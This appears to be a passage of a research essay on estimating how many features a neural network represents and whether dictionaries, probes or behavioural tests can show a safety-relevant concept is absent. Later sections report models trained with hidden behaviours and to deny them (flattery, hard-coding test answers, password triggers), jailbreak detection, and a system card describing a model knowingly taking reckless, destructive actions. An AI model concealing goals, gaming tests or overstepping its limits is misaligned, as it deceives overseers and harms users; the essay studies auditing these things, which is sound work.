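In real networks, some features are much more common than others, and a rare feature's variance is roughly proportional to its prevalence. If variance falls as 1/i, where i is a feature's rank, the participation ratio is about 37 for 10,000 features, 56 for a million, and only 74 for a billion. The ratio rises with the number of features, but we can't infer that number from it without knowing how the variances are distributed. Just 58 features of equal variance would give the same ratio as the 10,000 features above.

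The formula has the same form as the rule that Chun and colleagues derived for small samples, with the layer's width in place of the number of recorded neurons. It also separates two causes of the undercount. In an extremely wide layer, the second term would disappear and the participation ratio would be 1/S. For 10,000 features with variances falling as 1/i, that ratio is only 58 because the rare features have so little variance. The layer's limited width lowers it from 58 to 37.

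Shi and colleagues describe a related measure that divides a layer's dimensions among its features. If every feature's direction has length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. Each of the 10,000 features gets about a hundredth of a dimension, and the shares add up to about 99. With a million features, each would get about a ten-thousandth of a dimension, for a total of about 100.

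### Local dimension on the same layer

The intrinsic dimension of this layer is about five for either value of M, because only five strengths can change near a typical point. But running TwoNN on a sample of activation vectors would probably not give five. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that intrinsic dimension is a property of the underlying set from which the data come, not of a finite dataset, and the sample may be too small to reveal it.

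A million inputs would be far too small a sample here. The 10,000 features can form about 8 × 10^17 combinations of five, so if all combinations are equally common, almost certainly no two inputs would share one. As in the earlier example with 1,000 features, TwoNN would compare points on different pieces, which together spread through all 100 dimensions.

TwoNN would probably not return 100 either, because it is biased downward in high dimensions. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) also reports this bias for points scattered evenly through a cube. The estimate would likely fall between five and 100, matching neither the number of active features nor the width, and it would be far from M.

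### Dictionaries and probes on known features

A dictionary can exceed the limit of 100, but it mostly finds common features. Korznikov and colleagues built an artificial layer close to the one above. In its more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Combining their dictionary results with the participation ratio formula gives several counts for one layer.

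| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True number of features | 3,200 |
| Participation ratio, from the formula | 87 |
| Features active at once | about 20 |
| Features recovered by three types of autoencoder | 220–290 |
| Features recovered by TopK | about 1,380 |

The participation ratio and the number of active features are correct, but neither estimates the total of 3,200 features. The dictionaries were meant to find all 3,200 and had enough latents, so their shortfall is an error.

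A larger artificial layer gives similar results under more realistic conditions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and many belonged to hierarchies in which a narrow feature could be active only when its broader parent was. By their estimate, the feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. None of the autoencoders they tested recovered the features perfectly, even though the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction.

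The autoencoder that matched the true features best rebuilt the activations relatively poorly. Another type, which picks latents one at a time, rebuilt them well by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features. This is a reason for caution about Vompa's result on Qwen3-4B, where a similar method preserved the model's predictions better than a standard encoder.

Probing could give almost any count, depending on which concepts are on the list. If the 10,000 features in the earlier layer are equally common and always have a strength of 1 when active, a probe that points along a feature's direction would rank an input with that feature above one without it more than 99.9% of the time, so every feature on the list would pass. But a probe for "feature 7 or feature 12" would also rank inputs correctly about 99% of the time, and there are about 50 million such pairs.

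### Language models of different widths

Linear and local counts also differ in real language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared them in seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern, choosing each main word from a list of 50, and recorded the last token's activation vector in every layer. They then ran TwoNN on samples of 10,000 sentences to get the local count, and counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance to get the linear count.

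The number of components grew in proportion to the model's width, while the TwoNN estimate stayed on the order of ten. For every extra 1,000 dimensions of width, the average layer needed about 460 more components, and its TwoNN estimate rose by about two. On ordinary text from the Pile, it needed about 810 more components, and its TwoNN estimate rose by about 1.7.

The second trend is small per added dimension, but it was statistically clear. The widest of these models has about 5,000 more dimensions than the narrowest, so on ordinary text the fitted line rises by almost nine, which is substantial for a figure on the order of ten.

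The growth in the linear count doesn't show that wider models have proportionally more features. In the artificial layer with 10,000 features of equal variance, doubling the width from 100 to 200 raises the participation ratio from 99 to 196, even though the number of features stays the same.

Lee and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension fell, but the linear count of components rose, so one can't just be a scaled-up version of the other. They concluded that the linear count reflects the superficial variety of the text, while intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. In seven of the nine models they tested, which also included Llama and Mistral, the linear count closely followed the compressed file size of the sentences (a rank correlation of at least 0.86), but the TwoNN estimate did not.

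The evidence for this interpretation is suggestive, but each correlation is based on only eight sets of sentences. Shuffling also changes the last word, which was always one of 50 jobs in the original sentences but could be almost any word in the vocabulary after shuffling. Since the researchers recorded only the last token, some of the rise in the linear count may come from this greater variety of last words.

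Another part of the experiment tested whether TwoNN's estimate matches the number of free choices in a sentence. In one set of sentences, the generator made 12 independent word choices. In another, it tied words together in groups of four, which left three choices. TwoNN gave a higher estimate for the first set, as expected, but in the trained models the estimates differed by about 25, while the number of choices differed by nine.

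### A participation ratio below the intrinsic dimension

Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, but called the results nonsensical because they were lower than the TwoNN estimates. They expected any linear count to be at least as high as the intrinsic dimension, because a curved surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it.

That argument applies to the number of non-zero eigenvalues, but not to the participation ratio, which was only 4 in the earlier example with 1,001 directions. In Lee and colleagues' data, the directions that the participation ratio counted held only 60% to 80% of the variance. TwoNN can still detect variation in the remaining directions, so the two results are consistent.

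A 99% cutoff can also be misleading when a few directions dominate. In some middle layers of Pythia-160M, which has a width of 768, fewer than 50 components were enough to reach the cutoff on shuffled text. Lee and colleagues traced this to "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates with extremely large values. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% reduced the effect.

Counts that differ greatly in size can still rise and fall together across layers. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compared the dimension of each layer with how well its activations predicted brain scans of three people listening to podcasts. In three OPT models, the two correlated at between 0.82 and 0.96 whether dimension was measured with GRIDE, the 99% cutoff or the participation ratio. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.90 with GRIDE and 0.86 with the cutoff,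 but −0.05 with the participation ratio. Using only the participation ratio on that model would have missed the relationship.

### Several measures on one tabular model

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) applied three estimators to the same activations from TabPFNv2. This transformer reads a table in which only some rows have labels, such as the species of a flower, and predicts the missing labels. The table below gives averages over 49 datasets for five of the model's 12 blocks. The last column is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the label.

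| Block | Effective rank | Participation ratio | TwoNN | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 31% |
| 1 | 42.0 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 32% |
| 2 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 29% |
| 8 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 47% |
| 9 | 22.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 78% |

At block 0, the effective rank is 16 times the participation ratio. A single spectrum can produce both figures, so the gap doesn't require a mistake in either measurement. Suppose one direction holds 62.5% of the variance and 48 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then 2.5, and the effective rank is 40.4 if computed from standard deviations but only 8.3 if computed from variances. The published figures are averages, so the real spectra may look different from this example.

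The TwoNN estimate of 4.6 is also plausible. Some of the datasets, such as the iris measurements, have only four columns. Once the labelled examples are fixed, the vectors for new rows in these datasets have an intrinsic dimension of at most four, however many directions they spread across. But other datasets have many more columns, and a shortage of rows could make their estimates too low.

The measures also disagree about how the representation changes between layers. From block 0 to block 1, the effective rank rises slightly, the participation ratio falls and the TwoNN estimate nearly doubles. From block 8 to block 9, probe accuracy rises by 31 percentage points, yet the TwoNN estimate falls slightly. A layer can make labels easier to read without adding local coordinates by rearranging existing information so that a flat boundary separates the classes.

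### Errors and different questions

The table below shows what each method counts, where n is the number of inputs and m is the size of the dictionary. The last column covers errors in that count, not the difference between the count and M.

| Method | What it counts | Ceiling | What it depends on | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | Directions of variance, mostly the largest | d or n − 1, whichever is lower | Inputs and sample size | Too low with few inputs |
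| Effective rank | Directions of variance, with more weight on small ones | d or n − 1 | Inputs, sample size, and use of variances or standard deviations | Too low with few inputs |
| 99% cutoff | Largest directions needed for 99% of the variance | d or n − 1 | Inputs, sample size and cutoff | Too low with few inputs |
| TwoNN and GRIDE | Coordinates near a typical point | d in theory, but estimates can exceed it | Inputs, sample size and neighbourhood size | Too high with noise, too low in high dimensions |
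| Capacity bounds | Features that could fit | Set by the assumptions | Width, k and permitted interference | Either way if the assumptions are wrong |
| Alive latents | Dictionary entries that ever activate | m | Dictionary size, sparsity setting, seed and data | Too low if the sample misses rare latents |
| Probes | Listed concepts that pass a test | Length of the list | Concept list, labels and threshold | Too high through chance passes, too low with few examples |

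Some disagreements come from errors that researchers can detect by testing an estimator on data with a known answer. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports such a test of TwoNN, an intrinsic-dimension estimator, using 500 slightly noisy points on spheres with one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and TwoNN returned 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. Because the test used the same number of points and the same dimensions as the study's real measurements, the researchers drew no conclusions from their intrinsic-dimension results.

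TwoNN can fail even without noise. *IdEst* (2026) reports that it fails on points spaced evenly along a helix, which has a dimension of 1. Almost every point has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Only the two end points have a ratio near 2. With 200 points, the shortcut formula from the section on intrinsic dimension gives about 144, and doubling the number of points roughly doubles the estimate. More data makes the estimate worse because TwoNN assumes that points fall at random, and these are evenly spaced.

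Chun and colleagues offer an alternative that handles noise better. They apply their corrected participation ratio only to the points within a small ball, and shrink the ball until it contains as few as four points. In a noisy simulation, their method recovered the true local dimension, while TwoNN significantly overestimated it. On recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, their method gave a much lower estimate than TwoNN, though nobody knows the true dimension there.

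Too few inputs can also make linear counts disagree when the true dimension is the same. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) gives an example with points from a 100-dimensional cube. With 1,000 points, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the hundredth, which revealed the correct dimension, but there was no such drop with 50 points.

Other differences would remain even with unlimited, noise-free data, because the estimates measure different properties. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) makes this point about intrinsic dimension, covariance rank, effective rank and the number of factors, which need not agree. In the artificial layer, a participation ratio of 37, a local dimension of five and a total of 10,000 features are all correct.

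The same paper examines whether such counts stay the same when someone rewrites a network without changing what it computes. The cigar-shaped cloud from the first section has eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Dividing the activations by 3 along the long axis makes both eigenvalues 1 and raises the participation ratio from 1.2 to 2. If the next layer's weights multiply that axis by 3, the network's outputs don't change. The number of features also stays the same, because the rescaling only changes their directions. Normalisation steps in real transformers rule out many such changes, but the example gives another reason not to treat the participation ratio as a count of the concepts a network represents.

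Disagreements between dictionaries are harder to classify. The totals for the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries can all be correct counts of alive latents, but they can't all be correct estimates of M. An estimate would be too low if the dictionary missed features and too high if it split them, and nobody knows how large either error is in a real model.

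## Whether a count can show that a safety-relevant concept is absent

Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a network's features, which would let researchers make claims about all of them. If none of the features concerns deceiving the user, for example, then the network can't contain a circuit (a set of features and the weights that connect them) built on such a feature. A complete list would also let researchers convert each layer into an imaginary wider one with a separate neuron for every feature, so they could check for deception by looking through the neurons. Elhage and colleagues called this a significant step towards ruling out certain kinds of circuit, which is a more modest claim than ruling out a kind of behaviour.

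Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a commercial language model represents, so researchers have to decide how much they can conclude from an incomplete one.

### Four meanings of absence

Someone who says that a model lacks a concept, such as sycophancy, could be making any of four claims:

- No feature of the network stands for sycophancy.
- Nobody could tell from the activations whether a reply is sycophantic.
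- The network doesn't use any information about sycophancy when it writes.
- The model doesn't flatter users or agree with their mistakes.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and that sycophancy is more like a character trait. If training rewarded a model for agreeing with people, it might agree with them automatically, much as a person can be vain without thinking about vanity. A researcher could then correctly show that no feature stands for sycophancy, even if the model flatters every user. A model could also recognise sycophancy in other people's writing without being sycophantic itself.

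A probe can read information from a network that has no dedicated feature for it, as when it predicts dog heads from snouts and fur. Information can also be readable without affecting the output, which may have been true of the number of open brackets in the bracket-matching models. The Othello network, however, used the information that probes found. When researchers altered its activations so that a black piece would read as white, the network produced moves that suited the altered board.

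The claim about behaviour usually matters most for safety, and it is the one that a list of features bears on least directly.

### Totals and membership

Even a perfect estimate of M, the number of features in a network, can't show whether a particular concept is among them. Two networks could each have exactly ten million features, but one could have a feature for "the user intends harm" and the other a feature for a rare butterfly instead.

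Participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension are even less useful here, because adding or removing a rare feature hardly changes them.

Researchers who knew M could still work out how complete their list was. If they had found 9.9 million of ten million features, they would know that 1% were missing. But the chance that they had missed harmful intent would depend on how rare it is. Dictionaries tend to find common features first, so the missing 100,000 would probably be among the rarest, and a rare safety-relevant concept would be much more likely than average to be missing.

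### What a failed search is worth

Researchers can at least use dictionaries and probes to search for a particular concept. If the search fails, the probability that the concept is absent depends on how likely it was to be present before the search and on the search's sensitivity, which is the share of present concepts that it finds.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 models have the concept. A starting probability of 90% is reasonable for something like deception, which is common in almost any large collection of text. A search with a sensitivity of 60% and no false alarms finds the concept in 540 of the 900 models and misses it in 360. It also finds nothing in the 100 models that lack the concept. The concept is therefore present in 360 of the 460 models where the search finds nothing, or 78%.

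The failed search has therefore lowered the probability that the concept is present only from 90% to 78%. If the search had a sensitivity of 95%, it would miss the concept in 45 models, so the concept would be present in 45 of the 145 models where the search failed, or 31%.

| Sensitivity | Probability after a failed search, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 47% |
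| 60% | 78% | 29% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% |
| 99.4% | 5% | 0.6% |

Results for the London boroughs suggest a sensitivity of roughly 60% for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. But that figure is an average over one set of concepts, and rarer concepts were less likely to have a latent. If the sensitivity for a rare concept is really 10%, a failed search is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

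Repeating the search helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons. Three independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 60%, would all miss a present concept 6.4% of the time, so finding nothing in all three would lower the probability that the concept is present from 90% to 37%. Dictionaries trained with different seeds aren't independent, because they all tend to miss rare features. If all three miss exactly the same concepts, the probability is 78%, the same as after one search.

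### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionaries on the task of detecting harmful user intent from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

Their training set had about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests, which still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that the probes hadn't seen.

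The researchers compared ordinary linear probes with probes that used one latent or up to 50. They expected the latent probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the two training collections. If the latents matched the model's real concepts, those few inputs should also be the relevant ones.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations improved the single latent's performance considerably, and it sometimes came close to the ordinary probe but never matched it. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probes on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

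Someone who looked only for a harmful-intent latent could have concluded that the model lacked the concept, even though a simple probe could read it almost perfectly. The study is good evidence that the lack of a matching latent doesn't mean the information is unreadable. It doesn't settle whether Gemma has a dedicated feature for harmful intent. The probe may combine many weaker clues, such as violence, profanity and the typical phrasing of jailbreaks, or there may be one feature that the dictionary failed to learn. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructed activations did only slightly worse than probes trained on the originals, so the reconstruction kept most of the information, but no single latent contained all of it.

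Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment was a poor test of dictionaries. Even if a dictionary broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of its latents might do no better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the study instead tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the dictionaries hadn't found the right concepts. The team gave dictionaries a lower priority after this and several other disappointing studies, and said that these results alone wouldn't have been enough to make it do so.

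Another reader suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the testers'. Suppose a latent has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's labels for harmful intent. It would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on those labels, but it might better predict what the model does next. The reader proposed testing whether latents can predict when the model will refuse a request. This is sensible because the Othello probes also did badly until researchers tested the concept that the network actually used.

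In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI found that a probe trained on dictionary latents detected harassment and violence better than a probe trained on raw activations. They used 2,610 passages, GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's highest activation in each passage, then trained the probe on the roughly 1,000 latents that differed most between the two classes.

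The DeepMind team had also tried taking the highest activation in each prompt, but it helped only a little. They suspected that Gemma gathers the information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn, so there was little to gain from looking elsewhere. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models, tasks and numbers of latents, and a thousand latents can easily contain information that one latent lacks.

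Tillman and Mossing also found that probes improved when the prompt included a question, such as whether the passage contained violence. The improvement was largest when the probes had few training examples. A probe can therefore fail because the prompt did not lead the model to compute the answer, even if the model could easily do so.

### Why presence is easier to show

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends dictionaries by separating two uses. In the studies where dictionaries did badly, researchers named a concept in advance and tried to detect it or make the model express it. Dictionaries have done better at discovery, where nobody knows beforehand which concept will matter. For example, researchers asked a model to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the second line, which suggested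 that the model had already planned the rhyme. Researchers then confirmed this in experiments that changed the activations.

The DeepMind team's one positive result was also the discovery that a latent for question marks separated the harmless training prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team could then correct the data, which probably helped the ordinary probes too.

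An unreliable dictionary can still be useful for discovering concepts, because researchers can check each concept they find. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract more clicks, they can label the headlines by hand and test the idea without the latent. When a search finds nothing, they have no such check. Dictionaries have also done worst when researchers name the concept in advance, as they must to claim that a model lacks "the user intends harm".

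If a search has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a positive result is 60 times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. It would raise a starting probability of 10% to 87%. A negative result is only about 2.5 times as likely when the concept is absent as when it is present. To bring that ratio up to 60 at the same false-alarm rate, the sensitivity would have to be about 98.4%.

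System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, include claims that a concept is present. These are easier to support than claims that a concept is absent, because they don't require a complete list of features. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicates it is aware, while acting, that it is overstepping. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes dictionary latents as one of several "practical tools" that Anthropic used to investigate the model's behaviour.

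Marks doubts that researchers need a complete list. He calls the plan to make models safe by listing everything inside them "enumerative safety", and thinks people who were counting on it have good reason to be disappointed in dictionaries. But he expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already. That may be right for finding and fixing problems, but a partial method can't prove that a concept is absent, because the concept could be in the parts of the network that the method leaves out.

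### Rare, composed and context-bound concepts

Many safety-relevant concepts are hard to find for reasons unrelated to the quality of the method.

A rare concept is less likely to have a latent and is also hard to build a probe for. Chalmers notes that training a probe requires knowing the truth about each example, which is possible for a board game but much harder in realistic cases, and harder still for a system's goals. Nobody has a large collection of confirmed cases of a model hiding its aims from its developers, so researchers have to stage them, and a probe trained on staged deception could fail on real deception.

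Some concepts are combinations of others. The concepts of killing and of humans are active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers uses this example to argue that we also need to know how the system combines the active concepts, and whether the result is a goal, a belief or just a supposition. Any competent language model will have features related to killing and to humans, so a complete list of its features could look the same whether or not it had the goal of killing humans.

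The third difficulty is that a model may use a concept only in particular circumstances. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although the belief isn't active. Chalmers suggests that the equivalent in a neural network is information stored in the weights, not the activations. Dictionaries and probes can find only what the test inputs bring out, as with the capitals in Nadaf's steering tests. If a model behaves differently only when the prompt contains a certain password, activations from millions of prompts without the password might show nothing unusual.

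### Planted behaviours and miss rates

The calculation above needs a figure for sensitivity, which researchers can measure by planting something in a model and seeing how often a search finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or criticising AI regulation when specific laws came up. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

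An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if at least one was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool had a second AI model write many varied passages for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Access to dictionary latents made little difference overall.

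The latents did help in individual cases. With conversation alone, the agent detected one of the models that criticised AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations. With latents, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because latents related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with some tools that didn't use the model's internals.

If we treat these success rates as sensitivities and assume no false alarms and a 90% starting probability that this model has the behaviour, a failed investigation would lower that probability to 89% with conversation alone, 82% with latents and 36% with the best tools. Even these figures are optimistic, because each investigation ends with ten guesses whether or not any of them is right, so an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell a failure from a success. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the tests can't measure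 the false-alarm rate for clean models.

One of the hidden behaviours was that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped to find it. Several of them, including the dictionary, took activations from 50 general questions, which probably did not activate the model's concept of Anthropic researchers. The successful tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. This produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with that clue the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations.

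A search can also find the right evidence and still fail, because a dictionary's sensitivity depends partly on who is reading it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent reading it didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

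The chance of finding a hidden behaviour also depends on how the model was trained. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours using documents that described them, and used the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. When they used example conversations and the stronger kind, it was 22.2%. Nobody knows which case is closer to that of a concept a model picks up in ordinary training. The researchers note that narrow training of this sort tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, so naturally acquired behaviours may be even harder to find.

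### Testing behaviour directly

If the claim is about behaviour, testers can look for the behaviour itself. If they never see it in n independent conversations, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of such conversations, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of never seeing it would be about 5%. After 10,000 conversations without the behaviour, the limit is 0.03%. A service that handles a million similar conversations a day could still produce the behaviour up to 300 times a day.

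This limit is explicit, and a failed search for a latent doesn't provide one. But the limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Testers therefore also use elicitation, which means trying to bring the behaviour out, for example by giving the model solved examples, starting its answer for it, or training it further. An attempt that succeeds shows that the model is capable of the behaviour. The model may still be capable of it if every attempt fails, but failure after a wide range of determined attempts is much stronger evidence that it isn't than failure after a few casual ones.

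Behavioural tests can also suggest knowledge that a model doesn't have. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

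### Models that never learned

The best reason to believe that a model lacks a piece of knowledge is that it never had the chance to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents likely to contain the relevant biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of documents. The models trained on filtered text scored at about chance on questions that required them to rate each answer separately, and their general abilities didn't suffer.

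Researchers can use planted behaviours to measure how often a probe or dictionary misses something that is present, and could use filtered models to measure how often it reports something that is absent. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that researchers could study the internals of a network that lacks particular knowledge.

Filtering is never perfect, however. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that catches 98% of harmful documents but removes more harmless documents than harmful ones. Out of a million harmful documents, it would miss 20,000.

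That paper discusses an alternative in which training directs the unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the network, which developers can then delete. Knowledge from unlabelled examples tends to end up in the same part, and the method reportedly works even when the labels identify only half of the harmful material. It is easier to argue that knowledge is absent after this deletion than when a latent for it is missing, because the developers shaped where the knowledge went instead of searching for it afterwards.

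A model whose weights lack the knowledge needed for a behaviour can still produce that behaviour when someone supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Barez and colleagues make the same point about models that can use search tools.

It is also unclear whether filtering would work for something like deception. Two other studies found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, which don't require such knowledge. Deception looks more like a propensity, because it appears throughout novels, news and history, and a model could deceive people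 without specialised information.

### How quickly an ability returns

The amount of further training a model needs to show an ability could help to distinguish a suppressed ability from a missing one. A little training should bring back an ability that the model has only learned to suppress, but the model should have to learn a missing one more or less from the beginning.

Earlier methods of suppressing knowledge after training usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues stress that other attempts might succeed sooner, since such tests measure only how badly a model can behave under the attacks tried so far.

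The researchers took models that had been through ordinary training and suppressed their knowledge of the topic with a method that scrambles the activations on harmful text. They then trained those models further on Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the topic, and the suppressed knowledge soon came back. Those articles are unlikely to have taught the models the missing biology, so it must still have been there. The same training didn't improve the filtered models' scores.

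The speed of relearning is hard to interpret because it depends on how a model's weights express a function as well as on the information the model contains. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the filtered and unfiltered models after rewriting some of their weights in a way that left their outputs unchanged. A rewritten filtered model learned its training questions about as quickly as the original unfiltered one, and rewriting the unfiltered model could make it learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

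Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own. That seems too strong, because their training runs were short and they repeated each one only three times. Their result also doesn't explain why unrelated text restored the suppressed knowledge but not the filtered knowledge. But it shows that slow relearning alone can't prove that something is missing.

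They also give two simple mathematical examples in which a model holds information that barely affects its behaviour. In the first, the model is a single number that starts at zero. One training example moves it a tenth of the way towards either +1 or −1. If 50 later examples each move it a tenth of the remaining distance back to zero, it ends up at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's output is almost zero in both cases, so a behavioural test would find almost nothing, but the sign still reveals which training example the model saw first.

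In the second example, a layer gives the same output for every input, so no probe could read the concept from that output. But the features that feed into the layer are still intact, and a single training step on the layer's weights can restore the ability.
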